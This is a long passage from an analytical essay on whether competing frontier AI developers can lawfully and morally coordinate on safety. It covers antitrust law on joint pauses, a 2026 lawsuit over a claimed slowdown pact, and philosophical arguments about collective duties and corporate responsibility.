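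In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with non-members, using toxic emissions from more than 3,000 American plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. King and Lenox took this as a sign that some companies benefited from the programme's reputation without doing the work it required.

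In two studies published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme, but cut accidents by about 69%. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours. An AI industry code might likewise do most to prevent incidents that hurt the developer itself.

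The chemical code apparently did some good, so Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), went a little too far when she called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). But the code helped least where the harm fell on outsiders, and AI safety duties are mainly meant to prevent that kind of harm.

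A code with penalties might work better than one without them. American nuclear operators inspect one another with some success, though they are backed by a public regulator. AI developers could write penalties into a contract. For example, each could pay $1 billion into a fund and lose it if an independent auditor found that it had released a model without the agreed tests. This would change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma just as a government fine would. But the contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and only if a court would enforce it.

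### Why a pause may be an unlawful restraint

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Customers benefit when developers compete to improve their models, and an agreement to delay improvements takes away some of that benefit, even if the companies never discuss prices.

Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts judge such agreements in two main ways. Under per se treatment, a court condemns the agreement without examining its effects or justification, as usually happens when competitors fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs the agreement's harms and benefits to competition. Felstead thinks a contract to pause research and hold back models runs a considerable risk of per se treatment. A court might still choose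 the rule of reason because it has little experience with such arrangements.

An agreement to pause may be unlawful even under the rule of reason, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, hasty work and make buildings and bridges dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the prediction was true. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, so competitors could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition in their line of work was bad for the public.

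AI developers that agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. The main reason for their pause would be to protect people who might otherwise die in a catastrophe, including people who don't use their products. American antitrust law is poorly suited to counting that benefit. Developers have a better case for agreeing on common tests. Buyers can't easily judge a model's safety, so reliable test results could improve competition by helping them choose.

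The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Courts also generally refuse to enforce agreements that unlawfully restrain trade, so a company that broke an illegal agreement to pause development could keep its lead and resist paying the agreed penalty that was meant to deter it.

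Antitrust law allows a developer to slow down without an agreement, even if it does so because it has seen a rival slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms could in principle lawfully adjust their pace to each other's, but only if each learned promptly of the other's hidden capabilities. If they exchanged research plans and release dates to get that information, a plaintiff could use the exchange as evidence of an agreement.

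### Public goals in European law

The EU's equivalent of Section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It expressly covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and it makes prohibited agreements void. An agreement can escape the ban if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

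Public goals can count under these conditions. In 1999, the European Commission approved an agreement in which most washing machine makers promised to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient ones.

The European Commission took a very different view of three German car groups in 2021, when it found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, while Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. A joint AI pause would partly resemble both cases. It would hold back the most capable models, as the carmakers held back better exhaust cleaning, in order to keep dangerous ones off the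 market, as the washing-machine makers did with their worst products.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow wider social benefits to count if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the consumers in the market. That condition is easier to meet for AI than for most products because more than a billion people use it. Developers would still have to show that a pause was indispensable. The Commission may be unsympathetic, since the EU's top antitrust enforcer has argued that competition itself reduces AI risk (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

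### From incident reports to a joint pause

Developers can cooperate in many ways that restrict competition much less than a pause does. The table ranks forms of cooperation from safest to riskiest under American law.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data on safety incidents | Rule of reason, and probably lawful | Including prices, customers or release dates |
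| Joint safety standards | Rule of reason | Writing the standard to exclude a rival, or agreeing not to exceed it |
| A shared auditor | Depends on what follows from a failed test | Making one company's failure stop another company's work |
| A joint pause | Serious risk of per se treatment | Making it broad or open-ended |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that four developers founded in 2023, keeps to the safer kinds of cooperation. It funds safety research and runs a voluntary arrangement for sharing information about risks, but it has published very little about how the sharing works. When Felstead wrote in November 2025, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not a member, so a warning shared through the Forum might not have reached every American frontier developer.

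In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. The models were already public, so the results came too late to influence their release. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it would also show each company what its rival was about to sell.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out the most detailed scheme for a joint pause. In this scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models and withholds the related research. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work. All the developers then investigate, add safeguards and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

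Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this, which Felstead assesses under antitrust law:

- Voluntary pausing. Developers promise nothing to one another, and only public pressure makes them stop. There is little antitrust risk because there is no agreement, but there is also little assurance.
- A pausing agreement. Developers sign a contract to have their models tested, tell each other about failures and pause together. This gives the most assurance that companies can create by themselves, but it looks most like an unlawful restriction of output.
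- A mutual auditor. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails. Objective tests and an independent auditor would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. The risk remains, because one company's failed test still stops another company's output.
- A pausing requirement. A law or regulation orders developers to pause. Companies that restrict their output to obey it do not break antitrust law.

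The separate contracts in the mutual-auditor version offer less protection than they might seem to, because American courts can find a single conspiracy when competitors each sign with the same middleman knowing that the others are doing so.

Among the three versions without a legal requirement, stronger commitments carry more antitrust risk. A company needs to know that its rivals *must* stop, but an antitrust plaintiff would attack that obligation.

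### How public law changes the answer

Congress has reduced the antitrust risk for some kinds of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and widened in 1993, guarantees that courts will judge research joint ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Those that notify the government owe a successful plaintiff only its actual losses, instead of three times as much. Joint work on safety tests would probably qualify, but an agreement to pause probably wouldn't, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell.

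The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further for a narrower activity. It exempted companies from antitrust law when they shared information about cyber threats to prevent or investigate them. The Law Reform Institute, a non-profit that drafts legislation, used the Act as a model for a proposed Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. The May 2025 draft would exempt companies that exchange "information or assistance" to deal with the risks of frontier models. That wording plainly covers incident reports, but it is much less clear whether it covers a promise to stop training.

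American states can protect companies from federal antitrust law through the state action doctrine. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that limited how many raisins growers could sell freely. The growers could not lawfully have agreed on those limits among themselves, but the state had imposed them. Under later cases, private companies get this protection only if the state clearly expresses a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises what they do, so a state can't just permit rivals to make their own bargain. In 2015, the Court applied the supervision requirement to North Carolina's dental board because practising dentists controlled it. They had used the board to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. A state AI board controlled by developers' employees would face the same requirement.

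A law can also require competitors to cooperate. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation of 2006, requires any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it, with some exceptions. Companies that register the same substance must normally do so jointly. A lead company submits the shared information about hazards, and each company reports its own identity and uses of the substance. A company that needs a test on vertebrate animals must first ask whether results already exist, and may not repeat the test if they do. The owner of the results must share them in return for a fair part of the cost. If the companies can't agree on terms, the European Chemicals Agency can let the company that needs the results rely on them anyway.

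To guard against collusion, REACH also requires companies not to exchange information about their market behaviour, especially production capacity, sales volumes and market shares. A company may submit some information separately if joint submission would be disproportionately expensive for it or reveal trade secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead company about which information to use.

A law similar to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, could make AI developers report dangerous capabilities to a common register and share the tests that found them. Developers could then be sure that their rivals knew about a danger, without negotiating an agreement that a court might strike down. But REACH's registration rules make companies share knowledge about a substance without imposing a common limit on production, so a pause in AI development would need further legislation.

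### The dispute of autumn 2026

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that some safety conversations between developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on executives' public statements and press reports and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a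 legal risk.

The plaintiffs object to AI companies agreeing with one another to slow down. They say a slowdown would reduce the value of the subscriptions they pay for. They don't object to a company slowing down alone (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

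Plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case. The words "Dario is right" are weak evidence that anyone accepted a contract, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs have needed facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar conduct. The weeks of joint work that OpenAI confirmed could be stronger evidence, depending on what the companies discussed. Even a weak suit can hinder cooperation, because company lawyers will probably tell executives to say less to each other.

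Officials gave the companies little encouragement. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Later, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" means protecting an established company from new competitors.

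The White House Accord raised the question again at the end of September. Trump told reporters that the signatories were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Gan observes that the signatories' regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

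A president's signature does not exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and encouraged their programme of buying surplus petrol. The Supreme Court answered that only approval through the procedure Congress had set could have protected them. The Accord's signatories are probably safe comparing testing methods, but would be much less safe if they used the same meetings to agree when to release their next models.

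The Justice Department and the FTC could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance. In December 2024, they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, and by July 2026 they were working on a replacement (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)). The old guidelines presumed that a research collaboration was lawful if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. An agreement among all the leading AI developers would fail that test, because few or no comparable efforts would remain outside it.

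In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would make a joint testing programme less legally risky, but it couldn't have prevented *Buist*, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

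### Can safety talks shelter collusion?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion has a precedent. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on cleaner exhausts to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it.

Safety standards can also keep out competitors. In the early 1980s, the US National Fire Protection Association considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which would compete with steel pipes. Steel companies signed up 230 new members to attend the meeting and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld one steel company's liability in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Large AI developers could do something similar with a standard that only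 they could afford to meet, or one that treated publicly available model weights as unsafe in every case.

Companies would also have commercial reasons to pause. They can spend less on chips and researchers during a pause while still charging for their existing models. They would have a reason to exaggerate a danger when they were short of money, or to pause just as a new competitor was catching up.

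Supporters of legal protection mostly ask for something narrower. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) back a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Felstead would amend the research Act to allow pauses, but only for narrowly defined safety triggers, for a limited time and through a transparent, reviewable process. The Law Reform Institute's draft would let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct even if the exemption covered it. Some lawyers doubt that much new protection is necessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

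The safeguards for sharing incidents and tests are convincing. An independent body can collect the data, remove commercial details and pass on the warning, and a ban like the one in REACH can keep prices and sales volumes out of the discussion. The case for exempting a joint pause is weaker. Somebody has to decide whether the danger is real, how long the pause should last and whether it unfairly favours the company in the lead. If the developers decide, the exemption protects the conduct that antitrust law exists to prevent. A public agency could decide instead, but if it can hold every developer to its decision, it is already doing much of a regulator's job.

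## Can competing companies owe something together?

Antitrust law limits what AI developers may promise one another, but it doesn't determine whether they share a moral duty. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI could together keep the risk of a catastrophe low, but none of them could do it alone. If they already have a moral duty to do so, a regulator would be enforcing that duty, and a company that lobbied against the regulator would be resisting its own duty. If they have no such duty, the regulator would be creating a new burden and would have to justify all of it.

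Philosophers have debated duties of this kind since about 1970, mostly with bystanders, citizens or the whole of humanity in mind.

### The agency objection

The main argument against such a duty has two premises, which Wringe, in *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions And Pluralism*, sets out in order to reject them:

1. Only groups with a certain kind of internal structure can act.
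2. Only groups that can act can have obligations.

If both premises are true, an unorganised group has no obligations. The second premise gets much of its appeal from the principle that "ought implies can", which means nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

A company has the necessary structure because it has a board, managers and rules for making decisions, but the five developers together have none of these. OpenAI can't have a duty to control the industry's total risk because it doesn't control xAI's models. The five developers can't have that duty as a group because they aren't a single agent.

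The Frontier Model Forum gives developers some shared structure. They can use it to fund safety research together, but it has no procedure for deciding how fast to build models. In *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group*, de Haan and Schwenkenbecher point out that a group can have a structure for one purpose and lack it for another. For example, citizens can use the state's institutions to vote, but not to organise civil disobedience.

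### Strangers who could have organised

Virginia Held gave the classic reply in 1970, in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* In her example, seven strangers are in a subway car when one of them starts to beat and strangle another. None of the other five could stop him alone, but two or more almost certainly could, without serious injury. They do nothing for five minutes, and the victim dies. Held thought the five were responsible for failing to act as a group. In less obvious emergencies, where reasonable people might disagree about what to do, she thought bystanders could be responsible for failing to organise themselves to reach a decision.

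It is hard to say exactly what each passenger failed to do. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, considers three answers. The first is that each failed to subdue the attacker, but no passenger could have done that alone. The second is that each failed to go to the victim's aid, but doing so alone was too dangerous to be a duty. The third is that each failed to try to organise the others. Each passenger did have that duty, but it is an individual one, so it doesn't explain how the group failed.

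Schmid then imagines a passenger who calls the police and asks the others for help, but gets no answer. The group still failed, but this passenger did nothing wrong, despite belonging to it. A developer could claim the same excuse if it had opened itself to inspectors, told its rivals it was willing to slow down and asked lawmakers for a common rule. Posting a sympathetic message about a rival's essay would not be enough.

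According to Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, an early critic, Stanley Bates, objected that all of Held's groups had at least an informal way of making decisions. Passengers on a train, for example, can organize if one of them shouts. If Bates was right, Held's argument covers fewer groups than she thought, but it still covers frontier developers, because their executives know one another and those who signed the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly.

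Petersson adds that blame requires knowledge. If a man dies under a girder that any two people could have lifted, we blame only those who knew about it and chose not to help. The developers can hardly claim ignorance after more than 1,200 of their employees asked the government to prepare for a slowdown.

### Forming a group, or owing something without one

In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Stephanie Collins accepts that only agents can have duties. She argues that when only an organised group could do something morally important, individuals in an unorganised group can have a duty to take steps towards forming one. Once the organised group exists, it has the duty to act.

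Collins later divided groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives in a book that Gendreau (2020) reviewed in *Group Duties*. A collective has a shared procedure for making decisions, and only a collective can have duties of its own. A coalition has shared goals but no such procedure. The five developers are a coalition at most, because they all say they want to avoid a catastrophe but have no procedure for deciding together how to do it. For Collins, each developer would owe it to the others and the public to try to create that procedure.

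Unlike Held's passengers, who did nothing to cause the attack, developers create the risk. Two doctoral theses base a duty to organise on contributing to harm. Kahn (2013), in *Global Poverty, Structural Injustice and Obligations to take Political Action*, argues that people whose actions combine to cause serious harm must try to form a group that can prevent it, as a precaution. Elizabeth Cripps, in *Individuals, society and the world*, defends a collective duty to set up a global climate institution, partly because the harm from everyone's emissions was predictable. Both write about very large numbers of people. The argument is stronger for five companies, because each contributes a great deal and can measure much of its contribution.

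In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Wringe takes the more radical view that a group can have an obligation without being an agent. Wringe separates the group that has the obligation from the people who must respond to it. For example, the German people in 1945 arguably had a collective responsibility to bring members of the Nazi regime to justice. No German could do that alone, and Germany had no functioning state to do it. In Wringe's view, the obligation still belonged to the German people, and it required individual Germans to help build a state with a just legal system.

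He answers the "ought implies can" argument with the example of a loan. A borrower with no cash must still repay it if he can get the money from the bank. Similarly, if a group could organise itself, then in the sense that matters it *can* already do what it would be able to do once organised.

In practice, Collins and Wringe ask much the same of a developer. They disagree about what follows if every company makes a reasonable effort to organise and the effort fails. Wringe thinks the industry still has an unmet obligation, whereas Collins thinks the companies have done their duty and nobody has that further obligation.

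Wringe also briefly considers the possibility that outsiders could organise a group. He gives it little weight, because humanity has no outsiders and outsiders usually impose arrangements that suit themselves. AI developers do have a suitable outsider in the government. Wringe suggests in a note that a group might meet its obligation by accepting an organisation that someone else imposes. A developer's duty to organise could therefore be mostly a duty to accept a competent regulator and not to undermine it.

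### What five developers can do jointly

In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher (2013) accepts that only agents have duties but argues that several agents can hold one duty together. Suppose five passers-by see a car crash. Two of them warn the traffic, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. They have a joint duty to save him because they can do so together, although none of them could do it alone.

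Schwenkenbecher denies that all humans have a joint duty to stop climate change. They are too scattered to form a common goal or to know what the others will do. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher later wrote that joint duties are most likely in smaller and more cohesive groups. They list four conditions, in each case for agents who are conscientious:

- Each has reason to believe that the joint option is morally best.
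- Each has reason to consider that option when deciding what to do.
- Each has reason to work out its own part from there, and is able to do so.
- Together they are capable of the task.

Frontier developers easily meet the second and third conditions. Each knows roughly what its part would be, such as testing longer, admitting inspectors or delaying a training run. Each can also do its part separately by following a public plan, which is much simpler than acting in unison. Developers meet the fourth condition only in part, because companies outside the group, including Chinese ones, could keep racing. But even one developer's restraint made a large difference in Gan's model, whereas one person's emissions hardly affect the climate.

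The first condition causes the most trouble. People who put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and people who put it at 75% can disagree in good faith about whether a long pause is best, particularly if they also expect AI to cure diseases. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher think such reasonable disagreement could undermine a collective duty altogether. Still, a company can have reason to believe something it would prefer not to, so it can't escape the duty by ignoring the evidence. The disagreement also gives all five a strong reason to find out how large the danger is. Their joint duty to test models and share the results is therefore firmer than any joint duty to pause for a particular length of time.

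Even an agreed collective duty would not settle how much each company must do. *So What's My Part* (Schulz, 2023) compares this to sharing a birthday cake. The guests may together have a claim to the whole cake, but that doesn't determine how much each of them should take. If the five developers must together delay dangerous capabilities, somebody still has to decide whether the leader should wait longer than the others.

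In Schwenkenbecher's account, a person's duty to contribute ends when they have reason to believe that others whose contributions are necessary will not make them. Three people could then release one another from a duty by all refusing. Schwenkenbecher replies that each must first try, within reasonable limits, to persuade the others. It is also not enough for each to say "I will if you will", because all three could then wait forever for somebody else to start.

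The philosopher Robert Goodin found a way out, which Schwenkenbecher adopts. Each party should say: "I will if you will, and I will if you would do it on condition that I do." With two companies, it works like this:

1. B promises to wait if A waits.
2. A has promised to wait if B is willing to wait on that condition. B is, so A must wait.
3. A's waiting triggers B's promise, so B must wait too.

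The competitor clauses in developers' safety policies lack this second half. Anthropic, for example, commits to matching competitors that already have strong safeguards, but not competitors that would adopt them if Anthropic did. A company that added the second half would give its rivals a much better reason to adopt safeguards. But if all five companies exchanged such promises, an antitrust plaintiff could call the exchange an agreement. It is safer for developers to make the offer to a legislature and promise to support a rule that binds everyone. Under antitrust law, much of their duty to organise therefore becomes a duty to help create a regulator.

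### Are companies moral agents?

All of this assumes that a company can have moral duties. Most philosophers who write about organised groups think it can, but a substantial minority disagree.

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), Peter French argued that a company can have intentions of its own and that we can hold it responsible for acting on them. He imagined three Gulf Oil executives voting on whether the company should join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for voting yes, but the decision still counts as the company's own if it went through the proper offices and fits the company's established policies.

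Christian List and Philip Pettit added an argument from voting. Suppose a developer's policy is to delay a model if it is dangerous *and* its safeguards are too weak, and three directors disagree about the facts:

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are its safeguards too weak? | Should the company delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
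| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the delay itself, the company releases the model. If they vote on the two facts and then apply the policy, it delays the release, although only one director thought it should. The company's judgement depends on its procedure as well as its directors' opinions, so we can't always trace a bad decision to somebody's bad judgement.

This can leave nobody to blame for a disaster. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, retells Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the ferry company's safety procedures terrible at every level, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks holding the company itself responsible could have closed this gap in responsibility.

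David Rönnegard rejects this view in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015). He argues that a moral agent must be able to form intentions and choose freely between them, and that a company can do neither. It has no mind, and what we call its intention results from people's decisions. Blaming the company may also let those people off too lightly.

List's voting argument shows that a company's decisions can differ from its members' opinions, but not that the company understands right and wrong. The collective duty doesn't depend on whether List or Rönnegard is right, though. If Rönnegard is right, the duties fall on the people who run and own the companies. List would also hold people responsible when they carry out a company's decisions, authorise them or design its structure. The most powerful of these people at five developers would be a small group, and Collins's and Schwenkenbecher's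 arguments apply to them at least as well as to their companies.

List also remarks that a profit-maximising company may fit the economist's model of a purely self-interested agent better than any human does. A company may be able to recognise moral reasons but have no procedure that gives them weight, in which case its founders and directors are answerable for building it that way.

### What managers owe to shareholders

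Executives may reply that they have a prior duty to the shareholders, whose money they are spending. Milton Friedman, who gave the best-known version of this argument in 1970, held that managers should make as much money as possible while obeying society's basic legal and ethical rules, so even his view does not excuse breaking those rules for profit.

American company law gives directors more discretion than this reply suggests. Courts rarely overrule an informed decision that directors made in good faith, and an AI company's directors could easily justify two months of testing as protection against ruinous lawsuits. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects.

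There is also a limit to what shareholders can ask. People can't give an agent a moral permission they lack themselves. If I may not expose my neighbours to a serious risk of death for money, I can't acquire that right by buying shares and appointing a manager. Many shareholders wouldn't want the manager to take that risk anyway. Somebody with a pension fund owns a small part of several developers and of hundreds of other companies, and a catastrophe would damage them all.

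Directors who stopped all development while four rivals continued might destroy their company without making anyone safer. They could object to stopping alone because of their duty to shareholders, but they have no comparable objection to a rule that binds the rivals too.

### Fair competition and market failure

The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath compares markets with competitive sports in his account of business ethics, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). We let companies try to ruin each other, which would be appalling between neighbours, because competition gives customers better and cheaper products. A developer therefore does nothing wrong when it takes a rival's customers with a better model, even if the rival goes bankrupt.

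But competition justifies only the tactics that help produce those benefits. Markets fail when, for example, companies can harm outsiders without paying for the damage or customers can't judge what they are buying. The law can't prevent every such failure, so Heath asks companies not to profit from the ones that remain. He argues that they should, among other things, reduce the harm they do to outsiders, avoid creating barriers to new competitors and not oppose regulation meant to correct market failures.

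A developer passes Heath's test if it gets ahead by writing better software, but fails if it gets ahead by skipping safety tests, because the public bears most of the added risk. Heath's view also explains why an agreement between rivals to charge more deserves such different treatment from an agreement on a common testing standard. The first defeats the purpose of competition, while the second removes a harmful way of winning.

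Economists have a general objection to rules like Heath's. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when a market fails in one respect, fixing a different failure may not improve the result. If a careful developer slows down, its customers may move to a careless one, and the total danger could rise. This objection weakens the case for acting alone, but not Heath's rule about regulation. If a law makes every developer test its models, customers have no careless rival to move to, at least where the law applies.

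### From citizens to companies

Philosophers give several reasons why citizens should obey and support just institutions. They carry over to companies unequally.

John Rawls thought that everyone has a natural duty to comply with just institutions and to help establish them where they are missing, if the burden is small. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher suggest that if organisations such as universities, unions and media outlets are moral agents, they may share the duty to promote just institutions. The same reasoning would apply to AI companies. Supporting a common rule is far less of a burden for a developer than holding back alone, so Rawls's exception for large burdens rarely applies.

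A second reason is fair play, the principle that people who benefit from others' restraint should do their part. It applies strongly to developers because each gains when the others are careful.

Consent is often a weak basis for citizens' duty to obey their state, since most never agreed to it. Companies more often agree to the rules that bind them. The EU's Code of Practice binds only companies that sign it, and a company chooses to enter a market knowing that it has rules.

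The argument from democratic equality applies poorly to companies. A citizen who defies a fair vote treats her own opinion as worth more than her neighbours', but a company has no vote and no claim to an equal say. A company still owes a democratic decision respect because the decision belongs to the citizens, and it has a weaker claim than a citizen to disobey on grounds of conscience.

A company might still argue that justice is the state's business and its own job is to compete within the law. In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, Murphy (1998) rejects this division of labour as a matter of principle. He argues that the basic principles for designing institutions also apply to personal conduct. When institutions work badly, people may do more good by acting directly than by campaigning for reform. If that holds for companies, a developer can't justify waiting for a regulator before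 testing its models properly. A further reason to create an institution is that it assures each party about the others' conduct, an assurance Kant and Rawls both thought important.

### When rivals do not comply

Suppose two adults see two children drowning in a pond. Each adult could save one child, but one adult walks away. After saving one child, must the remaining adult save the other child too?

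Liam Murphy's theory implies that the adult who stays need not help the second child. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argues that the duty to help others is a shared project and that nobody has to give up more than she would if everyone did their part. Anja Karnein disagrees in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014). She argues that the adult who stays can fairly complain about the one who left, but that this doesn't justify refusing to help a child who still needs it. The political philosopher David Miller argues that the person who left remains responsible, so justice doesn't require anyone else to take over, though there may be humanitarian reasons to do so.

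Karnein's view seems right about the pond, where the second rescue takes little effort and a child's life depends on it. But none of the three concludes that the remaining adult may let both children drown. If a developer's fair share is two months of testing, a rival's refusal to test does not in itself reduce that share to zero.

Competition complicates Murphy's view because he measures a person's share by how much they have to give up. By Gan's figures, delaying alone costs a developer eleven times as much as delaying along with everyone else. Waiting about five days alone would therefore cost a company as much as waiting two months under a common rule. Murphy's limit on sacrifice might excuse a company acting alone from most of the two-month delay.

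This excuse fails for the most important safety duties, because Murphy's limit applies to the duty to help people, and developers mainly have a duty not to endanger them. If other drivers are drunk, I still have no right to drive drunk, even if I lose a race by staying sober. Murphy's limit might excuse a company from giving away expensive safety research that its rivals refuse to help fund, but it doesn't excuse releasing a model that could help somebody start an epidemic.

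On Karnein's view, careful companies owe more, although they can't make up for everything other companies fail to do. A company can't test a rival's secret model or repair its security, but it can publish safety research, warn the authorities and help others defend themselves.

A company might claim that it can do these things only by staying in the race, which was part of Anthropic's case against stopping alone. This claim could justify continuing only if the company's work removes more risk than its models add, and the company is a poor judge of whether it does. Even if the company is right, it has shown only that racing is better than stopping alone. It still has a duty to help end the race, and it loses much of its excuse for racing if it lobbies against a sound rule that would stop everyone.

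## What does an institution add to individual duties?

Frontier developers may need a regulator even if all of them take their moral duties seriously. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have considered whether conscientious people need a state, and most have concluded that they do need institutions, meaning lasting sets of rules and offices, such as courts or tax authorities, that keep working when the people in them change. These philosophers gave different reasons for their conclusion. Almost all of them were writing about human beings, and only some of their reasons also apply to rival companies.

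### Hume's meadow

David Hume, in *Of the origin of government*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), imagines two neighbours who share a meadow. They can agree to drain it because each can easily find out what the other thinks, and each sees that the project will collapse at once if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people could not do the same, because they would struggle to agree on so complicated a plan and each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Governments can build bridges, harbours and canals because officials don't need everyone's agreement to draw up a plan, and have no interest in letting any part of it fail.

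Five developers are much closer in number to Hume's two neighbours than to his thousand, but they meet neither of his conditions. They can't easily know one another's minds, because they keep their research secret and antitrust law limits what they may discuss. And if one skips its safety tests, the others may not find out for months. A regulator would therefore find it easier than Hume's officials would to consult everybody, but harder to find out who is doing the safety work.

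Hume thought people know they benefit from common rules but break them because a small advantage today attracts them more than a large one later. When they think about what they will do in a year's time, however, they prefer the larger advantage, so they are willing to set up a government that will restrain them when temptation comes. Each person also fears being "the cully [dupe] of my integrity", the only one who holds back while everyone else does as they please.

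Legislators could probably make a strict rule easier for companies to accept by having it start in a year, rather than in time to delay a model the companies are about to release. Companies may also be more willing to accept the rule before they know which of them will be in the lead.

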